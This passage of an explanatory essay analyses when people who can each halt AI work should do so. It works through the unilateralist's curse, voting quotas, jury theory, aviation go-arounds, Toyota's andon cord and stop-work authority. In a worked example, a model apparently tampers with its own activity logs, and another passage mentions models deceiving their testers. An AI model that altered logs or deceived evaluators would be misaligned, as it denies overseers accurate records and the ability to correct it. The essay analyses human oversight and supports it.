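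Publishing such figures is risky if *Racing to the Precipice* is right that teams take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. The figures are safer to publish once developers have an agreement to enforce, but developers would then need to check one another's conduct. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any limit on research needs auditors who verify how companies use their chips, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden research on unmonitored chips.

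Coordinated pausing can recreate the curse across the whole field. If every developer must pause when any one of them raises an alarm, the five developers are equivalent to five holders under a one-person rule. The next table uses the bell-curve model again, with one decider at each developer and independent errors.

| When all five developers pause | Someone does dangerous work (V = −σ) | Nobody does good work (V = +σ) |
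|---|---|---|
| Never, since each decides alone | 58% | 1 in 10,000 |
| When one objects | 1 in 10,000 | 58% |
| When two object | 1 in 360 | 18% |
| When three object | 3% | 3% |

The second row exactly reverses the two mistakes in the first. A mistaken stop also halts more work, because one alarm stops all five companies. If each developer's tests wrongly raise an alarm 5% of the time, with independent errors, the scheme stops about four and a half times as much safe work as it would if each developer paused only for its own alarm.

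But Alaga and Schuett's trigger is better than a private hunch, because other developers can examine a failed test and run it on their own models. One failure is strong evidence of danger across the field if the cause is a method that everyone uses, but if the cause is one company's mistake, the rest can learn that and resume. As inside a company, one alarm could justify a brief pause, and a longer pause only if other developers find the same danger.

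The trigger would also let a company that is behind gain from an alarm that stops the leader, and it would give the leader a reason not to look too hard for failures in its own models. Using a single auditor reduces both problems, but a flaw in the auditor's tests would mislead every developer at once. Common limits avoid the curse because they don't depend on which developer is most alarmed, but a limit in the wrong place is likewise an error for the entire field.

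Requiring two or three objections would prevent many false alarms, as the table shows, but only if the outvoted companies actually stop. A company that disagrees with a field-wide pause has the most to gain from continuing while its rivals wait, and a voluntary agreement may not hold it back. The higher quotas therefore probably need a government that can halt the work.

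## What should someone who can halt the work do, knowing that others can too?

Someone who can halt AI work usually can't choose the quota, but she can choose how readily she uses her right. Bostrom and colleagues propose the *principle of conformity* for people in her position. When several people share an aim and any of them could act alone, each should become less willing to do so, by just enough that the group no longer acts too often. If nine others hold the same right, she should therefore be more reluctant to stop the work than if she alone held it.

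The principle sets a target but doesn't specify how to reach it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who can halt the work can share what they know before deciding, defer to the group while still disagreeing, or privately adjust their estimates to account for the number of people who could act.

### Talking first

Sharing information works best when it is possible. In the bell-curve model, averaging the ten holders' estimates prevents nearly all the needless stops.

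But people who can halt the work don't always have the time or know who to tell, and some information is dangerous to spread. An engineer who finds that a model can help design a pathogen might not want to send the details to nine colleagues.

People may also still disagree after talking. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if rational people start from the same beliefs, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge among them, those probabilities must be equal. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this helps much in practice, mainly because people start from different beliefs. Two engineers with different views on how often models deceive their testers can read the same log and reasonably reach different conclusions.

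### Deferring to the group

A holder who still disagrees can keep her opinion and let the group decide. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". Their simplest example is a rule that only the tallest person may act. This removes the bias, because the decision no longer depends on whoever has the most extreme estimate, but it ignores everyone else's information. The tallest of ten holders would stop work worth +σ 16% of the time and fail to stop work worth −σ just as often.

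They take three other rules more seriously. People can follow existing laws or customs if doing so would remove the bias. Some scientific journals created such a custom in the early 2000s, after two published studies raised fears about biological weapons. The journals agreed to screen papers for easily misused material and seek outside advice on them. Where no suitable custom exists, people can hold a majority vote and accept the result. If they can't hold a vote, each can imagine one and act only if she expects a majority to agree.

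An imagined vote requires a holder to predict her colleagues' views, and people may overestimate how many others agree with them. Bostrom and colleagues think it would still help somewhat, provided that people with extreme views realize their views are extreme. A simple majority may also be the wrong quota for halting AI work. In the earlier example with a cost ratio of 100, the best quota for ten holders was five, or three if they shared half their error variance. A holder in the second case should ask whether two colleagues would join her, even if she is sure that most would not.

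It is also unclear who should have a vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who think an initiative is bad may never acquire the ability to carry it out, so a vote among those who can would be biased in its favor. Similarly, a vote among a developer's current staff leaves out anyone who resigned because the work seemed too dangerous, as well as the public, who would suffer from a serious mistake. But a person who intends to act whatever the result may have no fair claim to vote on what everyone else does.

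### Adjusting one's own threshold

Holders who can't talk to each other or vote can each require a worse estimate of the work's value before calling for a stop. A sensible holder asks what the work is worth if her estimate turns out to be the lowest. Bidders at auctions do something similar when they bid less than they think an item is worth, to allow for the possibility that their estimate is the highest. Economists call this *bid shading*.

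Suppose ten holders want to stop work worth +σ no more often than a single decider would, which is 16% of the time. All ten must let it continue in the other 84% of cases, so each must do so with probability 0.84^(1/10), or about 98.3%. On a bell curve, 98.3% of estimates lie above a point 2.12σ below the true value, so each holder's threshold for halting should be σ − 2.12σ, or −1.12σ.

Any one holder will see work worth −σ as better than −1.12σ, and so fail to halt it, about 54.8% of the time. The chance that all ten fail to halt it is 0.548^10, or about 0.24%. With this threshold, the ten holders stop good work as often as one person would, but they miss bad work far less often.

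| Ten holders | Stop good work (V = +σ) | Miss bad work (V = −σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0, independent errors | 82% | 1 in 100 million |
| Threshold −1.12σ, independent errors | 16% | 0.24% |
| Threshold −1.12σ, half the variance in common | 10% | 12% |
| Threshold −1.12σ, identical errors | 2% | 55% |

The bottom two rows show the danger of adjusting when holders make the same mistakes. Ten holders with identical errors are in effect one person, so they should not adjust. When half the error variance is shared, adjusting raises the chance of missing bad work from about 0.5% to 12%. The adjustment should therefore depend on the number of independent judgments, which at a real developer is probably well below the number of holders.

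How well adjustment works also depends on how many others do it. If only one of ten holders adjusts, the group still stops the good work 79% of the time. If all but one adjust, the figure is 28%, so a single person who hasn't heard of the curse undoes much of the others' restraint.

The −1.12σ threshold is set to match a single decider's rate of mistaken stops. Bostrom and colleagues instead choose the thresholds with the best average results, assuming that the value of initiatives varies around zero as much as estimates vary around the truth. For halting, their answers correspond to −0.54σ for two holders and −σ for four. The same calculation gives about −1.5σ for ten, who would then stop work worth +σ about 6% of the time and fail to stop work worth −σ about 2.6% of the time.

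These thresholds assume that it is right to continue whenever the work's expected value is positive. A brief stop can be worthwhile even then, for the option-value reasons given earlier, so the adjustment should start from the threshold that would suit a single decider. If one person should stop any work that looks worth less than +σ, ten people with independent errors should each use a threshold of about −0.12σ.

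A holder can also rely more on others if later reviewers will check the work. In Armstrong's example, a researcher's computer search finds a promising malaria drug but also flags possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass the drug on, because many later stages of drug development exist to find such problems. Someone reviewing an early experiment may be in a similar position, unlike the last person to review a model before its release.

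Armstrong thinks the curse is worse for rare disasters, where people have little data and their conclusions depend on which theory they use. In the formula, a larger σ moves the threshold further below zero, so holders who adjust for the curse show the most restraint where the evidence is poorest. Those may also be the cases where missing a danger would do the most harm, so a holder facing such a danger should start from a higher threshold.

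### What the others' silence means

A holder is *pivotal* when her choice decides the outcome, given what the others do. Under a one-person rule, she is pivotal only if nobody else stops the work. She can therefore decide whether to stop it by assuming that all nine of her colleagues would let it continue. If they have looked carefully, their willingness to let it continue is evidence that the work is safe.

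In the earlier voting example, ten holders are each right 84% of the time, 5% of the work is dangerous and the cost ratio is 100. One alarm and nine independent approvals leave the odds of danger at about 1 in 11 million, so an alarmed holder who reasons this way will say nothing.

Her colleagues can reason the same way, and *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* works out what follows. If everyone stays quiet whatever they see, their silence is no evidence that the work is safe, so anyone who is alarmed should halt it. But if everyone who is alarmed would halt the work, the others' silence is evidence of safety again, and she should stay quiet.

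The post resolves this circle by looking for an equilibrium, a pattern of behavior in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. In one such equilibrium, a holder who sees an alarm calls for a stop with some probability s, and a holder who sees none lets the work continue. Each silence then has probability 1 − ps if the work is dangerous and 1 − (1 − p)s if it is safe, where p is the chance that a holder's evidence points the right way. An alarmed holder is indifferent between stopping and staying silent when

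prior odds × cost ratio × p/(1 − p) × [(1 − ps)/(1 − (1 − p)s)]^(N − 1) = 1

For the ten holders in the example, s is about 42%. Each of them would suppress more than half of all alarms, including the sound ones.

| Ten holders, each right 84% of the time | Stop safe work | Miss dangerous work | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-person rule, acting on every alarm | 82.5% | 1 in 90 million | 0.78 |
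| One-person rule, in equilibrium | 50% | 1 in 80 | 0.54 |
| Quota of five, voting on their own evidence | 1.3% | 1 in 510 | 0.02 |

Pivotal reasoning reduces the average loss under the one-person rule, but it also removes much of the protection. With a quota of five, a holder is pivotal only if exactly four of the other nine call for a stop. In that case, the other votes, the prior odds and the relative harm of stopping or continuing wrongly almost balance, so her own evidence determines the better choice and she has no reason to vote against it.

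The theory comes from work on juries. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer considered a juror who privately thinks the defendant is innocent, on a jury that must be unanimous to convict. Her vote matters only if all the others vote guilty, which would suggest she is wrong, so she may vote guilty too. In their model, the unanimity rule can therefore convict more innocent people than a majority rule would. As the jury grows, the chance of a wrong verdict shrinks towards zero under the other voting rules but not under unanimity. An innocent vote corresponds to halting AI work, and a guilty vote to letting it continue.

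A group in which anyone can halt the work can do worse than one person deciding alone. Suppose dangerous and safe work are equally common, and stopping safe work is as harmful as failing to stop dangerous work. In equilibrium, each of ten people with the right to halt acts on only 24% of alarms. Together they stop 32% of safe work and miss 11% of dangerous work, while one person would stop 16% of safe work and miss 16% of dangerous work.

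That result depends partly on treating evidence as either an alarm or no alarm. Holders who can't tell weak alarms from strong ones can reduce needless stops only by ignoring some alarms at random. In the bell-curve model, they can ignore the weak alarms and act on the strong ones, and ten holders do much better than one if their errors are independent. A holder who learns about pivotal reasoning should therefore look more closely at how strong her evidence is. It would be a mistake for her to conclude that her colleagues must know better, especially if some of them haven't looked.

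### How communication changes the jury result

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) adds two features of real trials to the jury model: jurors can talk, and a jury that fails to agree produces a mistrial. With either feature, jurors can have good reason to vote on their own impressions, and unanimity can then outperform other voting rules.

A practice vote that doesn't count shows why talking helps jurors. If all of them report honestly, everyone learns how many received evidence of innocence, so no juror has to infer what the others know by assuming that her own vote will decide the verdict. Jurors have reason to be honest if they would all want the same verdict given the same information. But a juror who demands much stronger proof than the rest has a reason to misreport her evidence.

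A practice vote would help people who can halt the work in the same way, because they would learn from honest reports which silent colleagues had checked the logs and found nothing.

In the original jury model, one vote for innocence acquits the defendant, but if mistrials are possible, it leads to another trial. Likewise, someone whose objection would pause the work briefly for review needs less confidence than someone whose objection would end the project.

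People who can halt the work might not talk to each other, even if a rule makes talking useful. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) quotes Feddersen as saying that a unanimity rule "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". A rule that lets one person halt the work may have the same weakness, because that person doesn't need to persuade anyone.

### What people do in experiments

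*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested these predictions with groups of three or six people. Each group had to guess which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. One jar held seven red balls and three blue ones, and the other held the reverse. Each person privately saw one ball from the chosen jar, which pointed to the correct jar 70% of the time, and then voted. Some groups decided by majority, while others needed a unanimous vote to choose the jar that stood for conviction. Some also held a straw poll first.

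Under unanimity without a practice vote, theory predicts that people whose ball suggests innocence will vote guilty 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. They did so a little over a third of the time in the small groups and nearly half the time in the large ones. People voted against their own evidence more often in larger groups, but group size mattered less than predicted.

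Contrary to the theory, Guarnaschelli and colleagues found that groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. They explain this with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Under unanimity, a single vote to acquit prevents a conviction, so random mistakes protect innocent defendants. By analogy, a one-person rule might still catch dangerous work even if holders suppress many of their alarms, because only one holder needs to raise the alarm.

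Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, let groups of nine discuss a similar problem by text chat before voting. Majority, two-thirds and unanimity rules led to clearly different decisions when groups couldn't talk first. Discussion reduced those differences and improved the decisions. People mostly shared their private information truthfully, even when their interests partly conflicted.

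These results support talking with the others before halting the work, but the people in the experiments knew exactly how reliable each ball was. Nobody knows how reliable a new test of an AI model is, and the people who can halt the work have careers and friendships at stake. No published experiment appears to test the unilateralist's curse directly, by letting each member of a group act alone and varying the size of the group.

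The closest available evidence comes from auctions. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues in which firms bidding in federal auctions behaved very rationally, unlike the executives in Kagel and Levin's laboratory experiments. This may be because firms in a familiar market can learn from past bids, but people who can halt AI work will have few past halts to learn from.

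### Objections to conformity

#### The one person who is right

Conformity could silence the only person who has noticed a real danger. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history showing how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among them. In the 2013 version of the paper, Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle also seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and they call this "embarrassing".

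One of their replies is that people may remember the lone actors who turned out to be right and forget the rest. Another is that past societies may have been far too deferential, in which case the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. Correcting for the curse would now help if that deference has since faded, but if it persists, correcting for the curse without also reducing deference could make matters worse.

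*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post critical of the principle, argues that people still defer to others because they tend to conform, are loyal to friends, and face lawsuits and lost promotions if they dissent. It concludes that people who want others to hold back should explain the specific harm they fear instead of appealing to a general rule.

In the bell-curve model, suppose social pressure already makes ten holders wait until their estimates fall below −1.12σ. They then read about the curse and, unaware of the pressure's effect, lower their thresholds by another 1.12σ. If their errors are independent, the chance that they all fail to halt work whose true value is −σ rises from 0.24% to 32%. A developer should therefore find out how reluctant its staff already are to halt work before encouraging more reluctance.

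The principle also assumes that everyone shares an aim. A commenter on the post argues that this didn't hold for the Pentagon Papers, since many of the people who kept them secret had taken part in the conduct the papers revealed. Bostrom and colleagues respond to the case of Ellsberg, who leaked the papers, by suggesting that the imagined vote include more people, which might mean the public. In their 2013 version, they also warn that conformity can strengthen groups that are already powerful. For example, a cartel of mafia bosses would do less harm if each were ready to walk out. An engineer who suspects that her managers are hiding a danger to protect a launch date has little reason to defer to them.

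#### Conscience

Someone who defers to a group may have to let work continue that she believes may kill people. Bostrom and colleagues argue that many moral theories could still support deferring. A rule consequentialist, who judges rules by what would happen if people generally accepted them, could regard deference as a duty. Others could treat it as a practical guide to doing what is best, because someone who knows her judgment is fallible may do more good by following the group.

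That reply won't persuade someone who thinks she must never knowingly take part in a serious wrong, however the vote goes. But she can defer to the vote on whether to halt the work and still argue against the decision, put her objection on record, refuse to work on the project or resign, since none of these lets one person decide for everyone.

#### When the group shares an error

Agreement among colleagues is weak evidence if something could have misled them all. *When Consensus Acquits* considers courts whose judges may all have been subject to the same influence. Such a court looks most like an honest one when its judges are unanimous. The paper argues that the best rule can then be to acquit a defendant if every judge wants to convict, and to convict if some judges dissent. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaism, followed this rule.

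Even a small suspicion that the others relied on the same flawed evidence can change the result of pivotal reasoning. Nine independent approvals, each right 84% of the time, divide the odds of danger by about 3 million. But if there is a 5% chance that a flawed test would have reassured all nine whether or not the work was dangerous, their approvals divide the odds by only about five. An alarm from an equally reliable person whose evidence doesn't depend on that test multiplies the odds by 5.25, which roughly cancels the nine approvals.

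Conformity can also lead people to share the same errors if they start to conform in their beliefs. A commenter on the critical post proposes the slogan "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Having more people helps a group only if they reach their own conclusions before comparing them, so a holder who plans to defer should still write down her own estimate first.

### One engineer with an alarming result

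Suppose an engineer is one of ten people who can each halt a training run. An automated test indicates that the model has tampered with its own activity logs. The test gives this result in 60% of dangerous runs and 2% of safe ones, so the result multiplies the odds of danger by 30. If 5% of runs are dangerous, the odds rise from 1:19 to 30:19, a probability of about 61%.

She is considering a two-day stop. With the costs assumed earlier and no chance of catastrophe, the stop is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 7.5%. If two days are enough to find and deal with the fault only half the time, the threshold rises to 15%. On her evidence alone, she should stop the run.

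But the run is still going, and nine other people could have stopped it. The access records show that three of them examined the result and that six haven't opened it. She can ignore the six. What she should conclude from the other three depends on what they did:

| What the three silent colleagues did | Probability of danger |
|---|---|
| Each made a separate check that is right 84% of the time, and would have stopped the run if alarmed | 1% |
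| The same, but with a 10% chance that something misled all three | 21% |
| Each made a separate check, but would have acted on only 42% of alarms | 34% |

She should let the run continue in the first case and stop it in the other two. She can't tell from their silence which case she is in, so she messages the three to ask what they checked. She would learn less by asking only whether they think the run is safe, since all three could say yes for the same bad reason.

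Two of them reply within ten minutes that they relied on a note from the third, who had seen the test misfire after a restart. The third confirms that they looked into it once. The engineer now has one independent check instead of three. That check divides the odds of danger by 5.25, which leaves a 23% chance of danger.

That is enough for a two-day stop but not, under the same assumptions, for a six-month one. Even if a dangerous run had a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, the six-month stop would require a probability of about 26% that the run is dangerous. She calls the two-day stop and asks the team to repeat the test on a copy that hasn't restarted. If nobody had answered and the model could have done serious harm while she waited, she should have stopped the run anyway, because she had no good reason to assume that her colleagues had made three separate checks.

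## Do people with a right to stop use it too often or too rarely?

In the bell-curve model, when ten people can each stop good work, at least one of them does so 82% of the time. But in workplaces that have given people this right for decades, many people see a warning and carry on. Aviation regulators and safety specialists in the oil industry worry mainly about too few stops. The clearest example of too many stops comes from a parliament.

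### Aborted landings

An airliner has two pilots, one flying and one monitoring. In 2010, the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that either be able to call for a *go-around*, in which the crew abandons the landing, climbs away and tries again. It advised the pilot flying to respond at once, without debate. EASA's *Go-Around Callout and Immediate Response* (2010) extended the advice to Europe.

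Airlines also require crews to go around (break off the landing) when an approach is *unstable*, meaning that below a set height, often 1,000 feet, the aircraft is too fast, off its path, sinking too quickly or not yet set up to land. About 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews go around on only about 3% of those, according to Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report to the Flight Safety Foundation. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team Final Report* (2022) found the same 3% in US data. Crews went around on 16% of "egregious" unstable approaches, so they do respond to greater danger, but they still landed from about five out of six.

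Pilots were probably wrong to continue with many of those landings. Blajev and Curtis cite a study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which aircraft leave the runway, that found a go-around could have prevented 83% of them. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) warns that the practice is increasing. It estimates that continuing an unstable approach makes an adverse event 80 to 100 times more likely, though most of these events are hard or long landings and tail strikes rather than crashes.

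But not all of the 97% are mistakes. Most unstable approaches end in an uneventful landing, and go-arounds have their own dangers. Pilots reported that one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. Blajev and Curtis also concede that the Foundation's own criteria may have encouraged go-arounds from approaches with very little risk. The best go-around rate is therefore below 100%, though they clearly think it is far above 3%.

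Pilots' own hindsight also suggests that they stop too rarely. Blajev and Curtis report a survey of 2,340 pilots, who each recalled either a go-around or an unstable approach that they had continued. Pilots who had recently done both were randomly assigned to recall one or the other. Asked to rate on a six-point scale how strongly they agreed that they had made the right decision, pilots recalling a go-around averaged 5.7, while those recalling a landing averaged 3.5. Pilots who go around never learn whether they could have landed safely, so they may not recognize some needless go-arounds. The regret of those who landed is stronger evidence, because most of them described a normal landing and still doubted their choice.

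In the bell-curve model, giving more people the right to halt work adds little protection if they are all this reluctant to use it. If a crew goes around 3% of the time and its two pilots decide independently, each calls for a go-around about 1.5% of the time. If continuing such an approach is really worth −σ, each pilot behaves like someone who waits until the estimate falls below about −3.2σ. Ten holders with that threshold would stop good work worth +σ about once in 6,500 cases, but they would fail to stop bad work worth −σ 86% of the time.

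### Why crews continue

Most pilots who landed were confident in their ability to fly a go-around, and they rated it as highly as the pilots who went around did. They also reported no more company pressure to land. Only about 4% of pilots said their company reprimands crews for going around, while nearly half said it reprimands them for continuing an unstable approach.

The two groups differed far more in how they saw the danger. Pilots who recalled a go-around rated how risky or unmanageable the instability was at 4.2 out of 6, while those who landed rated it at 2.4. Those who landed also felt more pressure from the rest of the crew and were less comfortable challenging a colleague. In the go-around group, 56% remembered someone prompting the crew to break off the approach, compared with 13% of those who landed. Some of that gap is inevitable, because a go-around usually starts with someone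 suggesting one.

Many pilots also consider the rules too strict. On average, they thought an aircraft should be on the correct path by about 800 feet, and that they could correct its speed and rate of descent as late as 500 feet. Air Canada kept its targets at 1,000 and 500 feet but lowered the height at which an unstable crew must go around to 200 feet, and introduced new procedures to encourage compliance. The figures in Air Canada's *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)* show that the rate at which crews continued unstable approaches to landing then fell by between two thirds and three quarters. Some of this fall reflects the new limit, which gave crews longer to correct an approach before it counted as a violation.

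In AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026), Stuart Lau is harsher on crews who continue. He thinks they have few legitimate excuses and blames deliberate rule-breaking, poor teamwork or weak leadership by the captain. The survey suggests that many of these pilots saw little danger, which calls for a remedy other than discipline.

Experience can reinforce the mistake. Each uneventful landing seems to confirm that the margin was acceptable, which is why the Civil Aviation Authority calls the practice "insidious". Blajev and Curtis call the result the *normalization of deviance*, in which people come to treat departures from the rules as normal. The same could happen at an AI developer if staff repeatedly ignored odd test results and nothing went wrong.

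A pilot who does speak up may also fail to stop the landing. In 2007, the captain of a regional jet was monitoring an approach in snow. At 80 feet he said he couldn't see the end of the runway and called for a go-around. The first officer, who was flying, replied that he could see it and continued, and the aircraft ran off the end. In a more recent case published by Boldmethod, a pilot-training company, a captain admitted overriding the first officer's call after two warnings of sudden changes in the wind. In both cases the monitoring pilot had a right to call for a stop, but the other pilot was flying the aircraft.

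Low use of the right is not inevitable. Blajev and Curtis heard from a couple of airlines whose crews abandoned nearly all unstable approaches, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team found that compliance varied widely between airlines. The team could not tell whether training, culture or something else explained the difference.

### Toyota's cord

Toyota's assembly workers call for a stop very often, partly because the call usually doesn't stop the line. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes the company's description of the system. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, which lights a lamp, and a supervisor hurries over to help. The line keeps moving until it reaches a fixed position, and it stops there only if they haven't solved the problem.

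Most pulls of Toyota's andon cord don't stop the line, according to Lean Blog's *Demystifying Toyota’s Andon System* (2024). When one part of the line stops, the others can continue for a while because Toyota keeps buffers between them.

Estimates of how often workers pull the cord vary. Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) cites a BBC report of about 2,000 pulls a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, and two a week at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan. Gemba Academy, which teaches Toyota's methods, cites the Kentucky plant's virtual tour for a figure of 5,000 pulls a day, at a time when the plant was building 2,000 vehicles a day. If each of those pulls had stopped work for one minute, the stops would have totaled 83 hours a day.

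Lean Blog attributes Ford's low figure to fear and mistrust. The plant was new, and the two companies may not have used their cords in the same way, so the comparison can't show how much fear contributed. But Ford's workers almost certainly noticed more than two problems a week in an entire truck plant.

A needless pull of the cord takes a few moments of a supervisor's time, so Toyota's workers can reasonably pull it on a slight suspicion. Toyota's figures are therefore not evidence of thousands of mistaken stops. It would be more worrying if workers never pulled the cord. Taiichi Ohno, who developed much of Toyota's production system, said that a line that never stops is either extremely good or extremely bad.

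### Stop-work authority

In oil, gas, chemicals and construction, a right to halt work is usually called *stop-work authority*. Sallman and Engler (2022), in *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives*, a guide for the United Steelworkers union, define it as workers' right to stop unsafe work until the possible hazard has been thoroughly investigated and dealt with. The American Petroleum Institute treats it as a duty as well as a right, telling oil and gas workers in *Stop Work Authority* that they should stop if they think conditions or behavior are unsafe.

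Good counts of these stops are hard to find, but the industry seems to want more stops. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation for using the right. ISHN's *Sounding off to stop the hurt* describes a safety network in the Permian Basin, an American oil region, that honors workers who stop unsafe jobs and gives $1,000 for the top entry. The industry would have little reason to offer a prize for stopping if needless stops were its main problem.

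Workers stay silent for reasons besides retaliation. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) summarizes findings by Weber and colleagues (2018) from focus groups in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. Some workers feared others' reactions or losing their jobs. Others disagreed about the risk or doubted that colleagues would believe them.

A written policy can help, because a worker can point to it when stopping a job. But it can also shift blame onto workers, because companies often ask them to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work and can then hold them responsible for an accident if they didn't stop.

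Havinga and colleagues found a very different situation at a water utility, where one of them accompanied six repair crews during a three-month stay. Single-person crews handed over almost half their jobs, in whole or in part, and at least one crew stopped a job on more than half of the days observed. The operators didn't have to justify these decisions and rarely thought of them as safety decisions. They usually passed the job to a crew with better equipment, more people or more time left on its shift.

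Havinga and colleagues studied one organization, and their figures include every case in which a crew considered or decided not to finish a job as planned, not just safety alarms. But the crews' reasons show what affects how easily they stop. They carried on more readily when customers had no water, when they had already dug up the road, or when no other crew was available for an urgent job. At the most remote depot, where crews often heard what happened to the jobs they had handed over, they talked most about the extra work that stopping caused for colleagues.

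Written rules had less influence. The crews filled in safety checklists before hazardous jobs, but the researcher saw only one stop that followed from a checklist requirement. That job turned out to be inside a rail corridor and needed a railway observer, so waiting would make it safer. But crews ignored items they considered impossible to meet, because the next crew would have faced the same conditions.

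### The volunteer's dilemma

Fear of retaliation can keep a worker silent even when she is sure of the danger, and she may be even less likely to speak up if others could do it instead. Diekmann (1985) modeled this problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Everyone in a group benefits if at least one person acts, but whoever acts gives something up, so each person would prefer somebody else to do it.

In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone knows that the work is dangerous, whereas in pivotal reasoning, a holder stays silent because her colleagues' silence suggests that the work is safe.

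Suppose each of N people gains U if somebody stops the work, and anyone who calls for a stop pays a personal cost K, which is less than U. A person who speaks up ends with U − K. A person who stays silent gets U if anyone else speaks up, and nothing otherwise. If each of the others speaks up with probability p, they all stay silent with probability (1 − p)^(N − 1). Speaking up and staying silent are equally attractive when

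U − K = U × [1 − (1 − p)^(N − 1)]

which gives

p = 1 − (K/U)^(1/(N − 1))

If everyone speaks up with this probability, nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior. The chance that nobody speaks up is then (K/U)^(N/(N − 1)).

For example, suppose each person gains 100 if the danger is avoided but loses 10 in goodwill at work by speaking up. A person who knows that only she can stop the work will always do so. With two people, each speaks up 90% of the time, and both stay silent once in 100 cases. The last column of the table shows the results if the loss from speaking up is 50 instead.

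| People who can stop the work | Each speaks up (cost 10) | Nobody speaks up (cost 10) | Nobody speaks up (cost 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 25% |
| 5 | 44% | 6% | 42% |
| 10 | 23% | 8% | 46% |
| 20 | 11% | 9% | 48% |

Extra holders make the group less likely to miss a danger in the bell-curve model but more likely to miss one here, although the effect levels off. Once there are five people, the chance of a miss depends much more on what each person loses by speaking up than on adding another fifteen people. The group also gains nothing from its size, since each person ends up with 90 on average, which she could have guaranteed by always speaking up.

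The formula describes only one way the group might behave. If everybody expects one particular person to speak up, she will, and the others can safely stay silent, but it is hard to settle who that person is. People may also speak up together and share the burden, or wait to see whether anyone else speaks before deciding, which the model doesn't allow.

Theorists also disagree about very large groups. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) models people who dislike not knowing how likely the others are to act. In this model, adding people to a small group can still make it less likely that anyone acts, but in a large enough group somebody always does, because some members always volunteer and others never do.

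The dilemma probably explains little of what happens in cockpits, since many of the pilots who landed didn't think they were in much danger. It better fits the oil and gas workers who stayed silent. The water crews lost almost nothing by handing over a job, so they had little reason to leave the decision to someone else.

### A parliament that stopped too often

In the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, any deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed by objecting. A deputy first used this *liberum veto* ("free veto") to break a session in 1652, by refusing to let it run past its normal length. Between 1573 and 1763, parliament met about 150 times, and roughly 50 of those sessions ended without passing any laws, mostly because of the veto. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one session passed any laws. The constitution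 of 1791 abolished the veto.

Powerful families and foreign governments bribed deputies to break sessions, and factions used the veto against each other, so these failures are poor evidence about honest error. But they show how easily a rule that lets any one member stop the work can paralyze a large group. If 150 deputies each independently used the veto in only one session out of 370, nearly every deputy could go through a career without using it, but about a third of sessions would still fail, which is far too many.

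The veto also had none of the features that keep the disruption small when someone pulls Toyota's cord. It took effect immediately, nobody could lift it after checking the objection, and the next regular session was usually two years away.

### Which setting is most like AI work?

How readily people stop work seems to depend on what they personally stand to lose, how clear the danger is, and how quickly somebody checks the alarm. The table compares the settings on these three factors. The row for AI describes someone with the right to halt a large training run, and is partly a guess.

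| Setting | Personal cost of calling a stop | Signs of danger | Speed of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner approach | Low officially, but awkward between colleagues | Measured limits on speed, path and descent | Seconds |
| Toyota's line | Very low | Usually a visible fault | About a minute |
| Oil and gas sites | Sometimes high | Mixed | Until someone investigates |
| Water repair crews | Very low | Mostly visible at the site | Usually none needed |
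| Polish parliament | Low, and sometimes profitable | None required | None |
| AI training run | Possibly high | Often ambiguous | Minutes to days |

An AI training run seems closer to the cockpit and the oil site than to Toyota's line. Someone with the right to stop it may have to challenge a manager or delay a project that her colleagues have spent months on. Under the costs assumed earlier, a halt would waste $5.8 million a day in idle chips and staff, and everyone would know who had caused it. If the danger was real, she might get little credit, because the accident would never happen.

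The signs of danger in AI work are also less clear than those in a cockpit. A pilot can compare the airspeed with a written limit, and still usually lands even when the speed is outside it. An engineer who finds that a model has altered a log may have no agreed limit to compare it with, so she can more easily persuade herself that nothing is wrong. Ambiguous signs can also cause needless stops, but in the cockpit and on the oil site, uncertainty about the danger seems to be one of the main reasons people don't speak up.

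Fast review could offset some of this reluctance. A worker who pulls Toyota's cord knows that help will arrive within about a minute, and an engineer might raise an alarm on weaker evidence if she could expect an answer the same day. Without fast review, she must choose between a halt of unknown length and saying nothing. But an early alarm may not stop the work promptly. The OpenAI run continued for hours after a breach was flagged.

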